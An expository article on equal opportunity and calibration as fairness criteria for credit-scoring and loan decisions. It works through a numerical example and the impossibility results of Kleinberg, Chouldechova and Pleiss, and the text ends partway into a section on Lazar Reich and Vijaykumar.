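# Equal opportunity as a fairness criterion for automated lending, and its conflict with calibration

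## How a credit score becomes a loan decision

Equal opportunity requires a lending algorithm to give people who would repay a loan the same chance of getting one, whatever group they belong to. Calibration requires a credit score to mean the same chance of repayment in every group. For example, if a score means an 80% chance of repayment, then 80% of the men with that score repay, and so do 80% of the women. The two criteria often conflict when the groups repay at different rates.

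The groups are usually ones that anti-discrimination law protects, such as races, sexes or age bands, and the lending is mostly consumer credit. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, point out that US lenders have had a legal duty not to discriminate for nearly fifty years and have relied on algorithms for the vast majority of that time. Some lenders now automate the whole decision. On the large US online lending platform that Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, software both approves the loans and sets the interest rates.

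### From an application to a score

A lender builds a scoring model from the records of past customers. *Scoring and Modeling* (2024) describes the traditional method. It is a chapter of the manual that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank regulator, wrote in 2007 for its examiners of credit card lenders. The modeller takes a sample of accounts and sorts them into good and bad, normally with at least 1,000 of each. The sample also includes about 750 rejected applicants, whose behaviour the modeller has to guess. Lenders define "bad" differently, but for customers with strong credit records it normally includes falling 90 days or more behind. The modeller then looks for characteristics, such as past payment record, current debts and time in the present job, that separate the good accounts from the bad ones, and gives points to each possible answer. An applicant's score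 is the sum of the points.

Machine learning replaces the table of points with something much harder to read, sometimes with thousands of variables in it, but the output does the same job. Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin (2024), in *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models*, write it as

p(X) = Pr(Y = 1 | X)

where X is the information about the applicant that the model uses, and Y is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if the applicant would default. In words: of all the applicants who look like this one on paper, what share repay? A score of 90% therefore describes a class of similar-looking people. Any one of them will either repay or not, and the lender can't tell which.

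Saying that an applicant "would repay" assumes that the lender's prediction has no influence on the outcome. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, makes this assumption explicit. Loans fit it slightly imperfectly, since a lender who charges a low-scoring applicant more interest may make default more likely.

Many scores in daily use aren't probabilities. FICO scores, the best-known American credit scores, run from 300 to 850 and rank people by how likely they are to fall seriously behind on a debt in the next 24 months. To turn a score into a probability, the lender looks up how often past borrowers with that score defaulted, then adjusts for its own customers, because borrowers with the same score can default at different rates at different banks. Bankers call this conversion calibration. Calibration as a fairness criterion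 is stricter, because the probabilities must be accurate within each group and not just for the lender's customers as a whole.

The definition of default matters as much as the model. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), who proposed the equal opportunity criterion in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, used 301,536 credit scores from 2003. They counted people as defaulters if they left any debt unpaid for at least 90 days during the following 18 to 24 months. By that measure, 18% of people defaulted at a score of 620, a common minimum for loans at prime rates. The chance of default on any particular new loan was only about 2%. Two lenders using these different definitions could therefore give the same person very different probabilities of default and both be right.

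### From the score to a decision

The simplest way to use a score is to pick a cut-off, approve everyone at or above it and refuse everyone below. Where it should sit depends on what the two possible mistakes cost. Suppose a repaid loan earns the lender G and a default loses it L. A loan to someone with repayment probability p then earns, on average,

p × G − (1 − p) × L

which is zero when p = L / (G + L). This is the break-even rate. Above it, loans make money on average, so a lender who cares only about profit puts the cut-off there. As *Classification* explains, the best decision rule for given costs can generally take this form, a threshold on the probability. If both mistakes cost the same, the threshold is one half, and it rises as bad loans become more expensive relative to missed good ones.

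The break-even repayment rate varies a lot. In a lending demonstration in *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data* (2020), the lender gains 1 on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, so the break-even rate is 4/5, or 80%. Hardt and colleagues use 82%, which means a default loses about four and a half times what a repaid loan earns. *Fairness in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann, 2021) assumes that a good loan returns 26.64% of the principal. It also assumes that 55% of defaulters eventually pay everything back, 10% pay nothing, and the rest are spread evenly in between. The average default then loses 27.5% of the principal, and a loan breaks even at a repayment probability of about 51%. Much of the difference comes from how much the lender is assumed to recover after a default.

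In practice, lenders consider more than the formula when they set cut-offs. According to the FDIC, managers weigh the revenue from extra approvals against the extra bad loans, and often include marketing and customer service costs. A bank that wants to grow can lower its cut-off and accept the losses. Some banks have several cut-offs, each for a particular population, or a band of middling scores that they send to a person for review. Others combine two scores and treat an applicant who passes one and fails the other as a grey area. Prices also affect the cut-off. The lender that Coots and colleagues studied aims for higher returns on riskier loans, and a higher interest rate raises G, which lowers the break-even rate. Holding the price fixed and studying a single cut-off is still useful, because the fairness problem already appears in that simple case.

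### The rates and the criteria

Write Ŷ = 1 when the lender approves an application and Ŷ = 0 when it refuses. Four rates, each worked out separately for each group, do most of the work:

- The base rate, Pr(Y = 1), is the share of a group's applicants who would repay.
- The true positive rate, Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1), is the share of would-be repayers whom the lender approves.
- The false positive rate, Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0), is the share of would-be defaulters whom the lender approves.
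- The default rate among approved loans, Pr(Y = 0 | Ŷ = 1), is the share of approved applicants who default.

The false positive rate and the default rate among approved loans are easy to confuse because they have the same numerator, the number of defaulters who got a loan. The false positive rate divides that number by everyone who would default, including those the lender turned away, while the default rate divides it by everyone the lender approved.

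Demographic parity holds when the lender approves the same share of applicants in every group. Equalized odds holds when every group has the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. Equal opportunity requires only equal true positive rates. Calibration within groups holds when each score matches the actual repayment rate in every group, so that among applicants with a repayment score of 80%, for example, 80% repay in each group.

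Calibration, so defined, is a property of the score, which a lender could check before choosing a cut-off, while equal opportunity is a property of the decision. Moving the cut-off may change every group's true positive rate, but it doesn't change the score's calibration. The distinction isn't perfectly sharp, because Hardt and colleagues also define equalized odds for a score, and any single cut-off on a score that meets this definition also satisfies equalized odds. Still, asking whether a fairness claim concerns the scores or the approvals clears up much of the confusion.

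### A worked example

In this example, two invented groups, A and B, have 1,000 applicants each. The model gives every applicant a repayment score of 90%, 60% or 30%. The scores are calibrated within both groups, so multiplying the number of applicants with a given score by that score gives the number of them who would repay.

| Repayment score | A: applicants | A: would repay | A: would default | B: applicants | B: would repay | B: would default |
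|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 640 | 576 | 64 | 400 | 360 | 40 |
| 60% | 120 | 72 | 48 | 200 | 120 | 80 |
| 30% | 240 | 72 | 168 | 400 | 120 | 280 |
| All | 1,000 | 720 | 280 | 1,000 | 600 | 400 |

The base rates are 72% in A and 60% in B. Suppose the lender gains 1 on each repaid loan and loses 4 on each default, so it breaks even at a repayment probability of 80%. A loan in the 90% band earns 0.5 on average (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4), while one in the 60% band loses 1 and one in the 30% band loses 2.5. The lender therefore approves only applicants in the 90% band, and applies the same rule to both groups.

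| Result of approving only the 90% band | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 640 / 1,000 = 64% | 400 / 1,000 = 40% |
| True positive rate | 576 / 720 = 80% | 360 / 600 = 60% |
| False positive rate | 64 / 280 = 22.9% | 40 / 400 = 10% |
| Default rate among approved loans | 64 / 640 = 10% | 40 / 400 = 10% |

The lender does not look at anyone's group, its scores are accurate for both groups, and its loans to A and B default equally often. But it turns away 40% of applicants from B who would have repaid, compared with 20% of those from A. Among applicants who would have defaulted, those in A are more than twice as likely to get a loan as those in B. The policy therefore satisfies calibration but fails demographic parity, equalized odds and equal opportunity.

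The matching 10% default rates are something of an accident. They match because everyone the lender approved has the same score. If the lender drops its cut-off to 60%, it approves 760 people in A, of whom 112 default, and 600 in B, of whom 120 default. The default rates among approved loans are now 14.7% and 20%, although the scores haven't changed and the lender still treats equal scores equally. More of B's approved applicants come from the 60% band, and that pulls B's average down. (The true positive rates rise to 90% and 80%, which halves the gap without closing it.)

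A default rate averages over everyone approved, including people far from the cut-off, so it can differ between groups even when the lender estimates every risk perfectly and applies the same cut-off to everyone. Coots and colleagues call this the problem of inframarginality. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) finds such a gap in calibrated FICO data. Under the most accurate decision rule, 91% of the white people classified as repayers do repay, compared with 79% of the black people. Unequal default rates among approved loans are therefore weak evidence that a score is miscalibrated.

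Sufficiency normally means that applicants with the same score repay at the same rate in every group, which calibration within groups guarantees. Kozodoi et al. and Hurlin et al. also use the term for sufficiency at a cut-off, which means that applicants above the cut-off have the same overall repayment rate in every group. In the example, lowering the cut-off to 60% violates sufficiency at the cut-off but not sufficiency in the usual sense.

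### Which outcome is "positive"?

All the rates above treat repayment as the positive outcome. Many credit papers use default instead, because they treat the model as a tool for detecting defaults. Black and colleagues treat defaulters as the positive class when they explain a common measure of model performance, and Coots and colleagues discuss a lender that approves applicants whose default risk falls below a threshold. The FDIC notes that a high score can mean low or high risk, depending on how the modeller built the model. Even Hardt and colleagues describe the outcome as default in their introduction, then give "not defaulting" as an example of the outcome Y = 1 when they define equal opportunity.

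Under the reversed coding, a false positive is a would-be repayer whom the lender refuses, so equal opportunity requires equal *false* positive rates. In the example, with the cut-off back at 90%, those rates are 20% for A and 40% for B. The true positive rates, the shares of would-be defaulters whom the lender refuses, are 77.1% for A and 90% for B. An analyst who takes the formula from one paper and the coding from another will test whether the lender treats defaulters in both groups alike, which equal opportunity doesn't require.

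## What equal opportunity requires of a lender

In the example, the lender approved 80% of the would-be repayers in group A and 60% of those in group B. Equal opportunity rules out that difference. Hardt and colleagues define it with one equation:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, group A) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, group B)

Equalized odds is stricter than equal opportunity because it also requires the same equation to hold for Y = 0, the applicants who would default. Under both equations, the decision is statistically independent of group among people with the same outcome.

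The lender could satisfy equal opportunity by keeping the 90% cut-off for A and lowering B's to 60%. It would then approve 480 of B's 600 would-be repayers, or 80%, the same share as in A. It would also approve 120 of B's 400 would-be defaulters, or 30%, compared with 22.9% in A, so the policy would not satisfy equalized odds.

### The same criterion in the 1970s

After the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination by employers and federally funded universities, psychologists tried to work out what made a selection test fair. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces the literature that followed. In an early definition, T. Anne Cleary called a test biased if its predictions of performance were consistently too high or too low for some group. Thorndike objected in 1971 that a test could be unbiased in this sense and still select far fewer people from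 a group than could succeed. He proposed selecting from each group in proportion to the share of its members who would succeed.

Cole, in *Bias in Selection*, a report that the American College Testing Program published in 1972, went a step further. Cole required that

Pr₁(X > X₁ | Y > Yₚ) = Pr₂(X > X₂ | Y > Yₚ)

where X is the test score, X₁ and X₂ are the two groups' cut-offs, Y is later performance and Yₚ is the pass mark. If "approved" replaces "scored above the cut-off" and "would repay" replaces "would pass", this is the 2016 equation. Cole even called it the "equal opportunity model". (Hutchinson and Mitchell, who judge the two definitions identical, date Cole's to 1973.)

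In one of Cole's cases, 100 minority and 400 majority applicants compete for 100 places. A given test score predicts the same performance in both groups, but 31% of the minority applicants could succeed, compared with 50% of the majority. Taking the highest scorers admits 4.5% of the minority applicants and 23.9% of the majority. Equal opportunity requires a lower cut-off for the minority, which raises its admission rate to 16.4% and gives applicants who could succeed a 32% chance of admission in both groups. Across Cole's five cases, switching from a rule based on equal chances of success to equal opportunity lowered the success rate of those selected by at most seven percentage points.

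In 1976 Petersen and Novick added the second equation, which gives what is now called equalized odds, though they didn't recommend it. Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that Petersen and Novick wrongly thought it could hold only if the groups had equal base rates. Work on such formulas then largely stopped, because researchers had many definitions and no agreed way to choose between them. Four decades later Hardt and colleagues, who don't cite Cole, arrived at the criterion again.

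### The case for it

Hardt and colleagues argued for their criterion mainly against demographic parity, then a common definition of fairness. Their first point was that a lender who predicts perfectly can violate demographic parity. In the example, such a lender would approve exactly the 720 people in A and the 600 in B who would repay, giving unequal approval rates of 72% and 60%. It would still satisfy equal opportunity, because it would approve everyone in both groups who would repay.

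Demographic parity also allows a lender to choose borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. Suppose the lender approves the 640 people in A who score 90%, plus 640 people drawn at random from B. Both approval rates are 64%. But 256 of the borrowers from B would default, compared with 64 from A, and people who would repay still have a lower chance of a loan in B (64%) than in A (80%). This need not be intentional, since Hardt and colleagues note that it can happen when the lender has little data on one of the groups.

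Equal opportunity also permits carelessness. A lender that approved 80% of B at random would satisfy the criterion but make 320 bad loans. This illustrates the third argument, that the criterion moves the burden of poor prediction from the applicants to the lender. Hardt (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Machine Learning*, a blog post about the paper, adds that the lender is the one who can reduce that burden, by investing in better predictions.

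In the example, equal opportunity gives the lender a stronger incentive to improve its predictions for B. Suppose it could buy data that revealed exactly which of B's 200 applicants in the 60% band would repay. With a single 90% cut-off, the lender refuses the whole band, so the data would be worth 120 because it could make 120 good loans at a gain of 1 each. If it already approves the whole band to satisfy equal opportunity, the data would be worth 320 because it could avoid 80 defaults at a loss of 4 each. Cole made the same argument in 1972. When a test predicts badly for a group, a rule that requires a minimum chance of success tends to exclude that group, whereas equal opportunity makes the institution compensate by selecting more of its members.

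This argument is weaker than it looks, because the criterion doesn't set how high the shared rate should be. A lender that refuses everyone satisfies it. The lender could also leave B's cut-off alone and refuse a random quarter of A's 90% band, which would bring both true positive rates to 60%. That would reduce profit by 80, whereas lowering B's cut-off to 60% would reduce it by 200. The cheaper option denies loans to 144 people in A who would have repaid, and nobody in B gains a loan. The data on B would still be worth more to the lender than it would be without the criterion, but its value would be 200 rather than 320.

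### What the criterion leaves open

Equal opportunity does not limit how much a lender's approval rates for would-be defaulters can differ between groups. The 30% and 22.9% rates above could be 90% and 5%, and the lender would still meet the criterion.

Equal opportunity also covers only the decision to approve or refuse. If a lender charges borrowers in group B twice the interest, or lends them half as much, each loan still counts as an approval. Equalized odds requires the decision to be independent of group given the outcome, and the same requirement could also apply to a price or a loan amount. An auditor would have to test that separately.

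The true positive rate covers only people who apply. It leaves out those whom the lender's advertising never reached and those who stayed away because they expected a refusal, so discouraging applicants can improve the figures. If everyone in B's 30% band stopped applying, B would have 480 would-be repayers instead of 600. The lender's 360 good approvals would then make a true positive rate of 75% instead of 60%, which would close most of the gap without any additional loans.

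Finally, the criterion uses recorded repayment to measure who deserved a loan. Thorndike complained in 1971 that the debate on test fairness had assumed a "perfectly relevant, reliable and unbiased measure" of success, and Hardt and colleagues warn that the outcome a model predicts may be unreliable or biased. Suppose a lender gives late payers in A an extra month before it records a default. Some people in A then count as repayers but would count as defaulters in B. Comparing true positive rates can't reveal this difference, because the comparison uses the same records.

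### Two explanations for one gap

Even a perfect record of repayment isn't enough to identify the cause of a gap in true positive rates. Hardt and colleagues prove this for every test that uses only the score (or decision), the outcome and the group. They call such tests oblivious, and all the criteria defined so far are oblivious. The proof describes two lenders whose scores work in quite different ways but whose data are statistically identical.

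Let G be +1 for half the applicants and −1 for the other half. For this proof only, let Y be +1 for repayment and −1 for default.

**The profiling lender.** Repayment is more common in one group. The odds of repaying are e^(2G), so 88% of the +1 group and 12% of the −1 group repay. For each applicant, the lender sees a marker of group that equals G, such as the language spoken at home, and a measure of financial activity, X, that equals Y plus standard normal noise. Among people with the same outcome, X is unrelated to group.

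By Bayes' rule, seeing X multiplies the odds of repayment by e^(2X), so the odds become e^(2(G + X)). The most accurate score is therefore S = G + X. Two applicants with the same financial activity but from different groups get scores two points apart.

For the **wealth lender**, group, G, affects wealth, W, and wealth alone determines the odds of repayment, which are e^(2W). The most accurate score is S = W, and adding a marker of group would not improve it. Within each group, wealth follows a mixture of two normal distributions, each with variance 1, centred on G + 1 and G − 1. The share of people in the higher distribution is 1 / (1 + e^(−2G)).

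The profiling lender's score is G + Y + noise. Within a group, the scores of would-be repayers centre on G + 1 and those of would-be defaulters on G − 1, and the share of repayers is 1 / (1 + e^(−2G)). This gives scores exactly the same distribution as wealth in the other case, so the two lenders' scores have the same distribution within each group. At any score s, the odds of repayment are e^(2s) for both lenders, whatever the applicant's group. Since the groups are also the same size, the joint distribution of group, score and outcome is identical, and any test that uses only those three things must give the same result for both lenders.

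Suppose both lenders approve everyone with a score above 0, the score at which the chance of repayment is one half. Each then approves 97.7% of would-be repayers in the +1 group and 50% in the −1 group, so both fail equal opportunity by 47.7 percentage points. Both also satisfy sufficiency, so comparing the groups' repayment rates at each score doesn't distinguish the two lenders.

Subtracting G from the score produces equalized odds for both lenders. For the profiling lender, this removes the group marker and leaves financial activity. The wealth lender's score never used group, so the correction introduces it, taking a point from everyone in the richer group and adding one for everyone in the poorer group. Many people who would welcome the first change would want to debate the second.

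Access to the features may not be enough for an auditor to determine which causal story is true. The data could have columns for the marker, financial activity and wealth, with wealth always equal to the sum of the other two, and both stories would still be possible. The auditor would also need to know what the columns mean and which of them cause which.

### What causal assumptions add

In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017), Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, including Hardt, observe that the two stories can produce identical data only if "faithfulness" fails. Faithfulness is the assumption that causal effects don't happen to cancel out exactly. An auditor who assumes it can sometimes learn more from data. But Kilbertus and colleagues argue that violations arise naturally when people design predictors, which seems right here. The profiling lender's score leaves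 no further link between group and repayment because the lender chose the most accurate weights.

Even when we know what causes a difference between groups, we have to judge which causes are acceptable. Kilbertus and colleagues call a variable "resolving" if group membership influences it in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. Their example is admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower overall admission rate than men because they applied to more competitive departments. Anyone who accepts choice of department as a resolving variable will see no discrimination against women in that difference. Wealth could be treated as a resolving variable in lending, but someone who thinks discrimination caused the wealth gap may reject that.

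Later work tries to measure the separate causes. In *Equality of Opportunity in Classification*, Zhang and Bareinboim start from the observation that error-rate tests don't identify causal mechanisms. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) explains that their method splits a gap in error rates into the direct effect of group, its indirect effect through other variables, and a spurious part that group doesn't cause. The split depends on a causal model, which the auditor must supply and defend.

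Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, find that the right criterion to test can also depend on the causal structure behind the data. They start from counterfactual fairness, which means that a person would have received the same decision had they belonged to another group. If group membership distorts the recorded outcome, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity. If group membership and the outcome both affect who enters the data, it is equivalent to equalized odds. If group membership and financial records affect who enters the data, as when only some people choose to deal with a certain bank, it is equivalent to calibration. These results assume that group membership has no effect on the true outcome, so they don't cover the wealth lender.

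An auditor who finds a gap of 97.7% to 50% therefore can't conclude that the lender uses group membership or a stand-in for it. Nor can the auditor clear the lender by pointing to a difference in wealth between the groups, since the profiling lender's data would look the same. Equal rates don't show that a lender is fair either, because the lender that turned away a quarter of A's best applicants at random had no gap. Hardt and colleagues present their criterion as a way to find concerns that need further investigation, and deny that passing or failing it proves anything about fairness. For these two lenders, an investigator would have to find out whether the score depends on the language people speak at home or on the money they have.

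## Why equal opportunity and calibration conflict

The profiling lender and the wealth lender each used the most accurate score available and applied one cut-off to everyone, yet both failed equal opportunity by 47.7 percentage points. A lender that uses a calibrated score and a single cut-off satisfies equal opportunity only by coincidence. A lender with a calibrated score can still satisfy equal opportunity if it uses two cut-offs or alters the score. The common claim that calibration and equal opportunity can't both hold is too strong, and the well-known impossibility theorems rule out more demanding combinations of criteria.

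### One cut-off, differently spread scores

Take a score that is calibrated within a group and a lender that approves everyone who scores at least t. Adding up people's scores then counts the repayers among them, which gives

true positive rate = (sum of approved applicants' scores) / (sum of all applicants' scores)

or, after dividing top and bottom by the number of applicants,

true positive rate = approval rate × average score of those approved / base rate.

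In the example, this ratio is 0.64 × 0.9 / 0.72 = 80% for group A and 0.40 × 0.9 / 0.60 = 60% for group B. Once the score is fixed, the lender can choose only the threshold t. Everything else in the ratio depends on how scores are distributed within each group, and two groups rarely have distributions that produce the same ratio.

A group's true positive rate depends on how its scores are distributed, not just on its base rate. Suppose group C has 400 applicants who score 90% and 600 who score 15%. Its base rate is only 45%, but 360 of the 450 applicants who would repay score above the 80% cut-off, so its true positive rate is 80%, the same as A's. Now suppose group D has the same base rate as A, 72%, but the lender knows so little about its members that it gives them all a score of 72%. That score is calibrated, but nobody reaches the cut-off, so the true positive rate is zero.

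*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes the general pattern. The average of a group's true risks is its base rate, and the spread around that average depends on how well the lender's data predict repayment. The more informative the data, the further people's risks move from the average towards 0% or 100%. Once the lender has chosen an outcome, a set of data and a cut-off, the way a group's risks are spread determines all of its error rates.

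Inframarginality therefore affects true and false positive rates as well as default rates. Whether a lender holds two groups to the same standard depends on how it treats applicants at the margin, who only just pass or only just fail, and most would-be repayers may be far from it. A's higher false positive rate could therefore come from leniency towards A, but in the example it comes from A's larger number of high-scoring applicants.

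Inframarginality also weakens one of the arguments for equal opportunity. Hardt and colleagues argued that the criterion moves the burden of poor prediction onto the lender, which suggests that a gap in true positive rates reflects worse predictions for the group with the lower rate. The AUC, a common measure of predictive quality, is the chance that a randomly chosen repayer scores higher than a randomly chosen defaulter, with ties counting as half. In the example, the AUC is 0.81 for A and 0.80 for B. The lender ranks applicants almost equally well in both groups, but the true positive rates are 20 points apart.

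Corbett-Davies and Goel found something similar among criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida. Their model of violent reoffending had an AUC of 0.76 for black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants. But at a common threshold, it classed a much larger share of black than white defendants who would not reoffend as high-risk. Blurring the black defendants' scores could remove that difference, but only after the AUC for those scores had fallen to 0.57, barely better than chance. Hardt's incentive argument still holds, because a lender that predicted perfectly would have no gap, but the size of a gap doesn't measure how badly a lender predicts.

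### Why average scores can't balance

The modern theorems came out of a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to have received a high-risk rating as white defendants who did not reoffend. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that black and white defendants with high-risk ratings reoffended at similar rates. Both findings were correct, and several researchers set out to explain how that was possible.

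Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered three conditions. In lending terms, they are:

- Calibration within groups.
- Balance for the positive class: would-be repayers have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: would-be defaulters have the same average score in both groups.

"Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores" proves that a score can meet three conditions together only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly. The conditions are that the score is calibrated within each group, that would-be repayers have the same average score in both groups, and that would-be defaulters do too. The example meets only the calibration condition, because would-be repayers have an average score of 81% in group A and 72% in group B, and would-be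 defaulters have averages of 48.9% and 42%.

The proof is short. Let p be a group's base rate, y the average score of its would-be repayers and x the average score of its would-be defaulters. If the score is calibrated, the average score across the whole group equals the base rate:

p × y + (1 − p) × x = p

Moving the first term to the right gives

(1 − p) × x = p × (1 − y)

The two balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. If y is less than 1, dividing both sides by (1 − p)(1 − y) gives

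x / (1 − y) = p / (1 − p)

The left side is the same for both groups, so the right side must be too, which means the groups have equal base rates. The only other possibility is y = 1, in which case x = 0. Prediction is then perfect, with every would-be repayer scoring 100% and every would-be defaulter scoring 0%.

Suppose the lender adjusted B's scores so that its repayers averaged 81% and its defaulters 48.9%, as in A. B's average score would then be 0.6 × 81% + 0.4 × 48.9%, or about 68%, although only 60% of B would repay. On average, B's scores would be eight points too high.

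McNamara (2019), in *Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions*, turns this observation into a simpler proof. If both balance conditions hold, the groups' average scores differ by (y − x) times the difference in their base rates, where y is the average score of borrowers who repay and x is the average score of those who default. Calibration requires the average scores to differ by exactly the difference in base rates, so y − x must be 1, which only a perfect score achieves. An imperfect score that meets both balance conditions gives the groups average scores that are closer together than their repayment rates.

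The theorem applies however the lender arrives at its scores, so replacing the software with a loan officer wouldn't help. Equal base rates make the three conditions possible but don't guarantee them. A lender could then always meet them by giving every applicant the shared base rate as a score, but that would be useless for choosing borrowers. Kleinberg and colleagues show that if applicants with identical data must receive identical scores, deciding whether a more informative score can meet the conditions is NP-complete, which means no known method solves every large case quickly.

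Equal opportunity covers only applicants who would repay, so it doesn't include the balance condition for defaulters. It also concerns who gets a loan, whereas the theorem concerns average scores. The theorem therefore doesn't show that equal opportunity and calibration are incompatible.

### The arithmetic of approvals

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained the COMPAS dispute by looking at decisions instead of average scores. Write TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates, and PPV (positive predictive value) for the share of approved applicants who repay. In a group of N applicants with base rate p, the lender approves TPR × p × N repayers and FPR × (1 − p) × N defaulters. The ratio of defaulters to repayers among approved applicants is also (1 − PPV) / PPV. So

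(1 − PPV) / PPV = [FPR × (1 − p)] / [TPR × p]

and therefore

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

At the 90% cut-off, A has a base rate of 0.72, a PPV of 0.9 and a TPR of 0.8. The formula gives a false positive rate of (0.72 / 0.28) × (0.1 / 0.9) × 0.8 = 22.9%. For B it gives (0.6 / 0.4) × (0.1 / 0.9) × 0.6 = 10%. Both match the earlier table.

If two groups repay at different rates, a lender's decisions can't have the same positive predictive value (PPV), true positive rate and false positive rate for both groups unless the lender approves no defaulters or approves nobody. The same constraint applies to COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. In Chouldechova's data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so at any score cutoff where COMPAS had equal PPVs for the two groups, its error rates had to differ.

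Arithmetically, any two of the three quantities can still be equal. Suppose the lender could approve 480 would-be repayers in B along with only 53 would-be defaulters. B would have the same true positive rate (80%) and PPV (90%) as A, and its false positive rate would be 13.3%, compared with 22.9% in A. This would satisfy equal opportunity and make loans to the two groups equally safe. The lender can't do this with the data it has. It needs 120 more repayers from B, and the best band it can draw them from is one where two applicants in five would default.

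Writers often treat equal PPVs as calibration, which makes the conflict look worse than it is. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example where a lower threshold for one group equalizes the false positive rates but reduces that group's PPV from 68.5% to 53.9%. The book describes this as a loss of calibration and accuracy. But moving a threshold doesn't change anyone's score, so a calibrated score stays calibrated.

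Requiring equal PPVs can also have awkward results. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* looks for the most accurate decisions on FICO data that equalize repayment rates between black and white people, both among those classified as repayers and among those classified as defaulters. The best rule for white people has to pass over some of them in favour of others with lower scores, so it is not a cut-off.

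### A separate cut-off for each group

The most direct way to combine equal opportunity with a calibrated score is to keep the score unchanged and lower only B's cut-off to 60%, as before.

| Cut-offs | True positive rate (A / B) | False positive rate (A / B) | Default rate among approved loans (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for both groups | 80% / 60% | 22.9% / 10% | 10% / 10% |
| 60% for both groups | 90% / 80% | 40% / 30% | 14.7% / 20% |
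| 90% for A, 60% for B | 80% / 80% | 22.9% / 30% | 10% / 20% |

The true positive rates now match, and 60% of applicants with a score of 60% still repay in both groups. But the default rate among B's approved loans doubles to 20%. Chouldechova's formula connects this default rate to B's higher false positive rate: (0.6 / 0.4) × (0.2 / 0.8) × 0.8 = 30%.

The lender loses money on the 60% band, and whether it may lawfully use different cut-offs is a separate question. Different cut-offs also undermine one of the main reasons for wanting calibration, which, according to Kleinberg and colleagues, is that it justifies treating people with the same score alike, whatever their group. Here the scores are still calibrated, but an applicant with a score of 60% gets a loan in group B and is refused one in group A.

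### Withholding information

Another approach changes the scores and tries to keep them calibrated. In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues asked how much of equalized odds is compatible with calibration. They measured errors with average scores. For a lender, their generalized false negative rate is 100% minus the average score of applicants who would repay. This rate is 19% in A and 28% in B. The generalized false positive rate is the average score of applicants who would default.

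"On Fairness and Calibration" (Pleiss et al., 2017) shows that a calibrated score can equalize the groups' false positive rates, their false negative rates, or one weighted combination of the two. Equalizing two different combinations requires perfect prediction or equal base rates, as in the Kleinberg theorem. The proof of that theorem shows why. Within each group, a calibrated score satisfies (1 − p) × x = p × (1 − y), where p is the share of borrowers who repay, x is the average score of those who default, and y is the average score of those who repay. The group's false positive rate, x, and false negative rate, 1 − y, therefore rise and fall together along a straight line. The lines for two groups with different base rates meet only where both errors are zero, so a lender with an imperfect score can equalize either rate but not both.

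To reach such a point, Pleiss and colleagues assume that the lender can't improve its predictions for the group with the higher error. It must therefore worsen them for the other group. The method picks a random share of that group and replaces their scores with the group's base rate. The scores remain calibrated, because a random sample of the group repays at the base rate. The share to pick is

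(difference between the two groups' error rates) / (error rate if everyone in the better-off group received its base rate − that group's present error rate)

In the example, A is the better-off group. If everyone in A received a score of 72%, the group's generalized false negative rate would be 28%. The share is therefore (28 − 19) / (28 − 19), or 100%, so the lender has to discard everything it knows about the individual members of A.

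The result is absurd as a lending policy. Would-be repayers now have an average score of 72% in both groups, but a lender with an 80% break-even rate would refuse everyone in A while approving 60% of the would-be repayers in B. Balancing average scores can thus make the gap in approvals much worse. The example is also only just feasible. No calibrated score can give A's repayers an average below A's base rate, so there would have been no solution if B's repayers had averaged 71%.

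Equalizing the average scores of would-be defaulters is less drastic, but it would widen the gap between the groups' repayers from 9 points to 13.6. The lender would give a score of 60% to a random 38% of applicants in B, the group whose repayers already have lower scores.

Pleiss and colleagues raise two objections to their own method. It equalizes errors by making predictions strictly worse for one group, and it chooses the affected people at random, which is unfair to those who lose out. A better way of choosing people might answer the second objection. But Pleiss and colleagues also prove that no calibrated alternative has lower error under the same assumptions, so the loss of accuracy is unavoidable.

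Their experiments gave mixed results. On census income data, they equalized the false negative rates of men and women but widened the difference in false positive rates. On heart disease data, middle-aged and older patients already had similar weighted errors, so little had to change. With COMPAS scores, they could not equalize false positive rates, because the score for black defendants was so close to uninformative that no calibrated score for white defendants could match its error. They concluded that practitioners may often do better to choose either calibration or equal error rates than to pursue a weakened version of both.

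### A score designed for the cut-off

Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar (2021) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* by requiring calibration of the scores and equal error rates only of the decisions. They imagine a designer who supplies scores to a lender with a known cut-off. If the scores are calibrated within groups, a profit-seeking lender has no reason to consider anyone's group and will apply the same cut-off to everyone. The designer must then arrange the scores so that this cut-off produces equal error rates.

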